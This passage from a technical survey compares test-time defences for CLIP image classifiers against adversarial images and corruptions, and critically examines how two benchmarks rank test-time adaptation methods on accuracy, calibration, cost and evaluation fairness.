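| ViT-B/16 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 61.2 | 42.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 49.6 | 68.9 | 51.6 |

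TTP has the higher robust accuracy on all three encoders, but its lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.0 as the encoder gets larger. Training the border contributes little, since a fixed border without entropy minimisation or similarity weights already gave 37.5% robust accuracy with ViT-B/32.

The comparison doesn't include running times. An image that passes the check needs two runs of the image encoder, while one that fails also needs its views processed and a gradient step, so the average time per image depends on how many fail.

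Checking first also lets the operator treat clean images differently. When Li and colleagues applied TPT to the images that passed the check, clean accuracy with ViT-B/16 rose from 61.2% to 62.1%.

### Counterattacks on several views

Kim and Um combine the two approaches in MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack). It makes one altered copy of the image and counterattacks both versions in four steps, with a limit of eight levels. For each version, it also measures how far a further random alteration moves the embedding, relative to the embedding's length. This "corruption degree" $d$ sets the strength of the counterattack:

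$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - 0.7)/0.01}}$$

Kim and Um call this soft weighting, but the small divisor makes it nearly a hard threshold. The weight rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as $d$ goes from 0.68 to 0.72.

They tested MAC and earlier methods on ten datasets under PGD-100 at 4/255:

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| TTC | 56.6 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
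| TAPT | 60.4 | 12.3 | 3.57 |
| MTA | 60.1 | 25.8 | 6.68 |
| R-TPT | 59.3 | 37.5 | 6.73 |
| MAC | 58.7 | 45.2 | 0.14 |

TAPT ran on ViT-B/16 and the others on ViT-B/32. MAC has the highest robust accuracy and is much faster than R-TPT, partly because it can process many images together.

The table probably understates TTC's robustness. In the same study, TTC's clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 10 points below CLIP's, which suggests that it was run with two counterattack steps. Xing and colleagues found a similar loss with two steps, but a loss of 26 points with the five they recommend at this attack strength. Kim and Um's supplement makes a fairer comparison, using the five-step results on five other datasets under PGD-10 at 4/255. MAC leads there by 36.83% to 23.93%, a much smaller margin than in the table.

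MAC and TTP are harder to compare. On the eight datasets that both papers use, with the same encoder and nominally the same attack, MAC averages 42.6% and TTP 39.7%. But MTA averages 25.2% on these datasets in Kim and Um's tests and 35.0% in Li and colleagues'. Since MTA's average differs by about ten points between the two papers, the three-point difference between MAC and TTP is weak evidence of which is better.

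### What an attack reveals about the true class

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, use the adversarial perturbation as evidence. They alter an image in many ways, including crops, JPEG compression and blurring, keep the versions the model classifies confidently, and record how each one's embedding moved. The embeddings scatter around the original when the image is clean but mostly move in the same direction when it has been attacked, presumably because each alteration undoes part of the attack.

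Let $f_0$ be the original image's embedding and $\bar d$ the average movement from $f_0$ to the embeddings of the altered versions. Directional bias-guided defence (DBD) measures how closely the separate movements agree with $\bar d$ in direction. If the agreement is low, DBD classifies $f_0 + \bar d$, the average embedding of the altered versions. If the agreement is high, it moves the original embedding by $\lambda \bar d$, where $\lambda$ controls how far.

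Liu and colleagues report higher average accuracy on images attacked with PGD-100 at 4/255 than on clean ones, both across ten fine-grained datasets and across ImageNet and its variants. This happens because PGD uses the true label to choose the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label.

Suppose CLIP already mistakes a fox for a cat, scoring "fox" one unit below "cat". The attack lowers "fox" to six units below. After the alterations, "fox" averages 1.5 units below, an average movement of +4.5. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the defence adds $1.5 \times 4.5 = 6.75$ units, so "fox" finishes 0.75 units ahead. The attack has therefore helped the defence correct a mistake that CLIP would have made without the attack.

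Liu and colleagues take the result as proof that adversarial perturbations carry information about the true decision boundary. That seems right, but it also means their robust accuracy depends on facing a particular kind of attacker. An attacker who pulled the image towards a chosen wrong class, without using the true label, might reveal less about that label, and one who knew about DBD could try to make the movements scatter.

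### Attackers who know the defence

The main results above mostly come from attacks on undefended CLIP. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that CLIP's weights are public, while operators usually keep their defences private. This assumption is reasonable for a casual attacker, but it is a weak basis for security because a determined attacker can guess which published defence is running. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, have broken test-time defences on conventional models.

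In the TAME study, undefended CLIP's accuracy is 4.5% under PGD and 0.1% under AutoAttack, yet TAPT, R-TPT and TAME all do better against AutoAttack. In Kim and Um's tests, R-TPT's accuracy also rises from 37.5% under PGD to 43.4% under AutoAttack, and MAC's from 45.2% to 47.4%. If AutoAttack were the stronger attack on the defended systems too, it would lower their accuracy. A likely explanation is that AutoAttack stops soon after it has fooled plain CLIP, so its images are easier to repair than those that PGD has pushed further.

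Of these five papers, only Kim and Um's reports a result for an attack designed specifically against its own defence, MAC. They let the attacker compute gradients through all of MAC, using approximations for steps with no usable gradient. MAC's robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. They emphasise that this is still better than TTC, which reached 2.4% on the same images. R-TPT reached 36.2%, but the images were designed to defeat MAC, so this doesn't show that R-TPT is safer. MAC's 17.5% is an upper estimate, since a better attack could lower it.

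Xing and colleagues describe a suitable attack on TTC but don't report running it. The attacker would include a one-step approximation of the counterattack in the calculation and look for an image that CLIP still misclassifies afterwards. Li and colleagues test PGD and three other standard attacks, and Wang and colleagues test TAME against four, but neither group reports testing an attack that differentiates through the adaptation. Against TTP, an attacker could add a penalty that keeps the padded and unpadded embeddings similar, so the image would pass as clean and receive no defence.

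The difference in what attackers know also affects comparisons with retraining. On 16 datasets at 1/255, Xing and colleagues found that CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images with a method called TeCoA had a robust accuracy of 26.54%, compared with 39.17% for TTC. However, TeCoA's attacker had the fine-tuned model's weights and so knew the whole defence, while TTC's attacker knew nothing about the counterattack. Clean accuracy can be compared fairly because it involves no attack, and it was 40.25% for TeCoA and 59.75% for TTC.

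### The cost on corrupted images

Most images have not been attacked, so a defence also has to work on clean ones. R-TPT does this well under natural shifts. Kim and Um measured an average clean accuracy of 53.8% for R-TPT on ImageNet and its four variants, compared with 50.6% for plain CLIP, 50.1% for MAC and 45.5% for TTC.

A method that protects CLIP against adversarial images may still fail badly on corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise. In TTABC, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, R-TPT scored 4.54% on ImageNet-C, while zero-shot CLIP scored 25.51%.

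The scores don't make the cause clear. Replacing the original prediction with a combination of views can't explain it alone, because ZERO does that too and loses less than three points. One step of prompt tuning can't either, since TPT does about as well as zero-shot CLIP. R-TPT's reliability weights might give too much influence to crops with little recognisable content, or the benchmark's settings might not suit the method. Running R-TPT on ImageNet-C without the weights, and then without the prompt update, would help separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the result is a good reason not to use R-TPT on badly corrupted images, but it doesn't establish that resisting attacks generally conflicts with resisting corruption.

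The other defences could have a similar problem. The five papers list no corruption benchmarks among their datasets, so they don't show whether TTP's check would flag heavy noise as an attack, or whether MAC would counterattack a photograph taken in fog.

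## How much of the reported gain survives controlled comparison?

TPT keeps most of its reported gain under controlled comparison, while TDA loses about two thirds of its gain. Shu and colleagues reported that TPT raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 3.6 points on the four natural shifts, and two later benchmarks measured gains of 3.6 and 2.7 points. Karmanov and colleagues reported 63.89% accuracy for TDA, 4.5 points above CLIP with 80 templates. In the same two benchmarks, TDA was only 1.4 and 1.3 points above CLIP when both methods used a single template.

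Two benchmarks, TTA-VLM from Sheng and colleagues and TTABC from Huang and colleagues, each re-run many methods in one codebase instead of copying scores from earlier papers.

| | TTA-VLM | TTABC |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 episodic, 7 online | more than 20, plus Tent, SAR and DeYO |
| Models | CLIP (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32), SigLIP, three fine-tuned versions of CLIP | CLIP (mainly ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50) |
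| Test sets | ImageNet, four natural shifts, ten fine-grained sets | the same 15, ImageNet-C, streams ordered by class |
| Class descriptions | "a photo of a" in the main tests | "a photo of a" by default, with exceptions |
| Online batch size | 1 | 64 for methods that need a batch |
| Other measures | calibration, out-of-list detection, adversarial robustness, time, memory | time, memory |

TTA-VLM leaves out methods that need a language model, an image generator or statistics from ImageNet. TTABC includes some of these and follows each method's original configuration where it has one, so TPS uses its GPT-4 descriptions and OnZeta uses seven templates.

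### The best method depends on the shift

Both benchmarks tested ViT-B/16, so their scores can be set side by side (all in %):

| Method | Natural shifts, TTA-VLM | Natural shifts, TTABC | Fine-grained, TTA-VLM | Fine-grained, TTABC | ImageNet-C, TTABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.20 | 57.20 | 63.71 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
| TPT | 60.80 | 59.91 | 64.85 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| C-TPT | 59.33 | 55.62 | 64.14 | 62.67 | 24.80 |
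| TPS | 61.77 | 63.01 | 64.64 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| ZERO | 62.48 | 60.93 | 63.92 | 64.11 | 22.95 |
| TDA | 58.62 | 58.50 | 66.29 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| DMN | 62.52 | 57.81 | 66.76 | 64.81 | 25.80 |
| ECALP | 58.86 | 60.21 | 67.95 | 68.03 | 29.76 |
| OnZeta | – | 59.86 | 65.75 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| DeYO | – | 57.86 | – | 64.33 | 34.98 |

In TTABC, a different kind of method leads on each type of shift. TPS, which adjusts class prototypes, is best on the natural shifts. On the fine-grained sets, the top five methods all use evidence from earlier images. The best of them, OnZeta, tracks how often each class occurs and adjusts the class representations, without storing any images. ECALP, in second place, links similar images and class descriptions in a graph and passes labels along the links. On corruptions, the four best methods all update normalisation layers.

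Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each shift changes. A sketch of a fox still matches the word "fox" reasonably well, so a small correction to the class prototype may be enough. The name of an aircraft variant is much less informative to CLIP, and the missing information can come from a stream of aircraft images but not from crops of one photograph.

The number of images per class doesn't alone explain the difference. EuroSAT has 810 per class, compared with ten for ImageNet-V2, and supplies 44% of TDA's average gain on the fine-grained sets. But TDA gains 3.0 points on textures, with 36 images per class, and only 1.1 on ImageNet-R, with 150.

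Which method ranks first is less certain than the overall pattern. In TTA-VLM, with one template, TPS falls behind DMN, ZERO and two other methods on the natural shifts. OnZeta drops from first place on the fine-grained sets to below TDA, although it still beats every episodic method. TTABC also averages OnZeta's predictions over five random stream orders, according to its list of settings. If it does average predictions rather than accuracies, OnZeta has an advantage it could not get from a single pass through a stream.

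The result for corruptions comes only from TTABC's tests with the vision transformer. Plain Tent does worse than TDA in those tests, so updating the normalisation layers is not enough without DeYO's or SAR's additions. With ResNet-50, ECALP reaches 14.02% on ImageNet-C, while BATCLIP's normalisation updates reduce accuracy both there and on the fine-grained sets, where it falls from 55.94% to 23.85%.

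### Progress since TPT

On the fine-grained sets, the best later episodic method with ViT-B/16 beats TPT by 0.01 points. The online method ECALP gains 4.2 points over zero-shot CLIP on the same sets, while TPT gains 1.1. Sheng and colleagues' conclusion that later methods offer only limited gains over TPT is therefore right for episodic methods on these sets, but it understates the gains from online methods.

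On the natural distribution shifts, ZERO beats TPT by 1.7 points, but three quarters of that lead comes from ImageNet-A. The lead also depends on the encoder and grows to 2.9 points with ViT-B/32.

A comparison can easily credit DMN's memory of past images with a gain that comes mostly from its use of multiple views. The version in the table makes 64 views of each new image and reaches 62.52% accuracy on the natural shifts. When Sheng and colleagues ran DMN without these views, its accuracy was 57.78%. The memory therefore adds 0.6 points to zero-shot CLIP, and the views add another 4.7. TTABC's score for DMN is almost identical to the score without views, which probably explains why the benchmarks disagree.

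The two benchmarks also give opposite results for C-TPT, a version of TPT with an extra loss meant to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy. On the natural shifts, it gains 2.1 points in TTA-VLM and loses 1.6 in TTABC. In the benchmark papers, Huang and colleagues say the extra loss spreads the class embeddings apart, while Sheng and colleagues say it draws them together. A shared codebase makes methods comparable within a benchmark but doesn't guarantee that the benchmark implements each one correctly.

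### Starting from a fine-tuned model

An operator with some labelled images might fine-tune CLIP first and adapt it afterwards. Sheng and colleagues tested this with three models fine-tuned on ImageNet: CoOp, the adversarially trained TeCoA, and MaPLe, which learns prompts for both encoders. The table gives accuracy on the fine-grained sets before adaptation, and the change in points from four methods:

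| Starting model | Before (%) | TPT | ZERO | TDA | ECALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 55.84 | +1.96 | −0.08 | +2.26 | +3.54 |
| CoOp, ResNet-50 | 56.20 | +0.92 | −0.18 | +2.23 | +2.28 |
| TeCoA, ResNet-50 | 36.23 | −0.27 | −1.70 | +3.72 | +4.96 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.71 | +1.14 | +0.21 | +2.58 | +4.24 |
| MaPLe, ViT-B/16 | 64.63 | +0.66 | −0.28 | +1.23 | +3.16 |

The paper's results support its conclusion that episodic methods combine poorly with fine-tuning, but not its conclusion that online methods do too. TDA gains as much on CoOp as on plain CLIP, and both memory methods gain more on TeCoA. The gain on TeCoA is of limited use, because TeCoA with ECALP is still almost 15 points below unadapted CLIP on ordinary images. The TeCoA results also call for some caution, because the table prints identical rows for OnZeta and DMN.

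Results on SigLIP are also mixed. Sheng and colleagues tested only episodic methods on it and found little or no gain on the fine-grained datasets, where ZERO lowered accuracy from 73.89% to 71.41%. On the natural shifts, however, ZERO raised accuracy from 67.34% to 72.44%, about the same gain as on CLIP, and most of that gain again came from ImageNet-A.

### Calibration, out-of-list images and attacks

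A model is well calibrated if its predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. TTA-VLM measures the expected calibration error by sorting predictions into 20 equal ranges of confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{20} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in range $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the average accuracy and confidence in that range.

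With ResNet-50 on ImageNet and its four variants, the calibration error was 6.1% for CLIP, 11.5% for TDA, 12.0% for C-TPT, 16.4% for TPT, 36.5% for TPS and 53.0% for ECALP. ECALP's average accuracy on these sets was 46.1%. If it is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 99%, so its scores hardly work as probabilities. Rescaling them could reduce the error without changing any prediction. Without rescaling, a rule that relies on the adapted model's confidence will fail. For example, ACTOR's entropy threshold of 0.2 would send almost nothing to the annotator.

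To test out-of-list detection, Sheng and colleagues removed half of the classes from each fine-grained list and checked whether confidence separated images of the remaining classes from images of the removed ones. This is harder than telling photographs from house numbers, because the removed classes might be other flowers or other aircraft. CLIP's AUC was 66.2%, and every episodic method lowered it, by 0.6 to 4.1 points.

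For online methods, accuracy was measured only on images of the listed classes. Mixing in images of the removed classes lowered it by 0.35 points for TDA, 1.2 for OnZeta and 2.1 for DPE, which updates prototypes along the stream. These losses are small, but they don't show how well the methods could have rejected images of the unlisted classes.

The robustness test used PGD-100 attacks at 4/255, crafted against undefended CLIP. The aircraft column nearly repeats the clean scores of a different encoder, so it is probably an error. On the other nine fine-grained sets, ZERO and R-TPT both average 39.6% and MTA averages 26.7%, while TPT and TPS stay below 0.1%. R-TPT comes from the same research group as the benchmark, yet it only matches ZERO. Because ZERO tunes nothing, combining the views appears to provide most of the protection.

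In another experiment, which comes close to test-time poisoning, Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream and measured accuracy on the ordinary ones, using ResNet-50. The attack aimed only to make CLIP misclassify the altered images, but it also lowered accuracy on the ordinary ones. TDA's average fell from 58.05% to 56.45%. On EuroSAT, TDA fell from 33.28% to 23.12%, losing its entire gain over CLIP, and DMN without views fell from 35.78% to 14.83%, well below CLIP. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the memories store adversarial images and build inaccurate prototypes from them.

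### Time and memory

Sheng and colleagues timed every method on 1,000 ImageNet images with ViT-B/16. Both benchmarks recorded peak GPU memory:

| Method | Time, TTA-VLM (s) | Memory, TTA-VLM (GB) | Memory, TTABC (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.5 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| TPS | 62.1 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| OnZeta | 72.6 | 31.1 | 1.31 |
| TDA | 73.9 | 1.4 | 1.34 |
| MTA | 124.4 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| ZERO | 384.3 | 1.6 | 1.78 |
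| TPT | 441.5 | 14.7 | 3.80 |
| BATCLIP | – | – | 8.54 |
| DynaPrompt, which tunes several prompts | 1,157.1 | 43.0 | – |

Some of these figures reflect the code more than the method. TPS appears faster than plain CLIP, although it processes 64 views and takes a gradient step. ZERO takes three times as long as MTA, although both use the same kind of views and neither tunes anything. OnZeta's memory use differs more than 20-fold between the benchmarks.

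The large differences in running time are easier to trust. TPT has to send gradients back through the text encoder for every class, while TPS changes only the finished class embeddings. In TTABC, most methods without gradient updates took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per ImageNet-A image, compared with 0.21 for TPS, 0.35 for TPT and 0.57 for BATCLIP. DiffTPT, which generates new views with a diffusion model, took 21 seconds per image, or almost 44 hours for all 7,500, and was less accurate than TPT on that dataset.

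### Streams where classes arrive in blocks

TTABC also tests streams in which images of the same class arrive close together. It divides the stream into time slots and draws each class's share of every slot from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's concentration parameter controls how strongly each class is concentrated in a few slots. In the most extreme version, all images of one class arrive before the next class begins.

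Huang and colleagues found that the online methods for CLIP stayed fairly stable on such streams, mostly close to zero-shot accuracy, and did somewhat worse as the blocks became more pronounced. They attribute this stability to CLIP's knowledge of class names. But many of these methods never change the model's weights, so they could hardly collapse as Tent did on the class-ordered streams in the NOTE experiments, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

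Two methods, StatA and MOON, benefited from the blocks because they classify a whole batch together and estimate which classes it contains. On the fully separated stream, StatA reached 53.51% and MOON, which shares its first author with TTABC, reached 71.02%. If a batch of 64 images contains a single class, even a mediocre classifier may identify it by combining many weak predictions. The gain is only available to an operator who can wait for a full batch and whose stream comes in blocks.

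### Why published scores are hard to compare

The choice of prompt template can matter more than the method under study. Bang and colleagues ran TDA twice on the four natural shifts with ViT-B/16, changing only the templates. TDA scored 59.37% with "a photo of a" and 64.01% with the templates from its own paper. That 4.6-point difference is well over three times what ACTOR's human labels added to the higher score. TPT scored 60.25% with the single template, so a table could show TDA almost one point behind TPT or almost four points ahead, depending on TDA's templates.

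A fair comparison has to run both methods with the same templates, because templates affect some methods more than others. In TTA-VLM's test on textures, using several templates together raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.9 points and ZERO's by 3.1, but made some online methods worse. Subtracting a fixed amount for templates therefore wouldn't make the results comparable.

Differences in tuning can be just as misleading. When Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of 500 on ImageNet-A, accuracy varied by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. TPT gained 4.2 points over zero-shot CLIP at its default rate, but only 1.8 at a fifth of that rate. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test labels but ran TPT at the lower rate could report a lead of two points even if the new method were no better than TPT at its default rate. The benchmarks don't fully remove this problem because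 they often use the original developers' recommended settings, which those developers may have chosen on the same test sets.

The order in which test images arrive matters for methods with a memory. Huang and colleagues sorted ImageNet-A by the entropy of CLIP's predictions. TDA reached 49.51% when the images CLIP was most confident about came first and 48.11% when they came last. Zero-shot CLIP scores 47.87%, so TDA's gain was 1.6 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second. OnZeta's accuracy changed by only about 0.2 points. With random order, TDA's accuracy fell between its two sorted results. TTABC used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little.

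The same method name can refer to different procedures, depending on batch size and resets. A method that receives 64 images at once can use the other 63 when predicting each one, while online methods in TTA-VLM can use only the current image and what they kept from earlier ones. TPT without resets collapses on ImageNet-A, so a score for "online TPT" means little unless the paper gives the reset interval.

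Labels can enter a comparison less obviously than through ACTOR's queries. PromptAlign, the label-free baseline for TAPS, starts from MaPLe's prompts, which were trained on labelled ImageNet images. In TTABC it scores 64.70% on the fine-grained sets, 0.9 points above CLIP. But MaPLe without any adaptation scores 64.63% in TTA-VLM, so nearly all of the apparent gain may come from the earlier training. Sarkar and colleagues measured 66.92% for PromptAlign on the same ten datasets, 2.2 points above the TTABC result. That difference is more than four times the 0.48 points that TAPS gained from its human labels.

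### Selection methods without an independent comparison

Neither benchmark includes methods that request labels during use, so SimATTA, CPATTA, TAPS and ACTOR are not ranked. Both also omit selective adaptation with CAS, Ramen's support sets, EATA, NOTE and RoTTA, as well as the methods designed to screen for images outside the class list (SoTTA, AdaND, ROSITA and CLIPTTA).

The benchmarks also don't mix domains within a stream, so they don't test TDA, DMN and the other memory-based methods in the situation Ramen was designed for.
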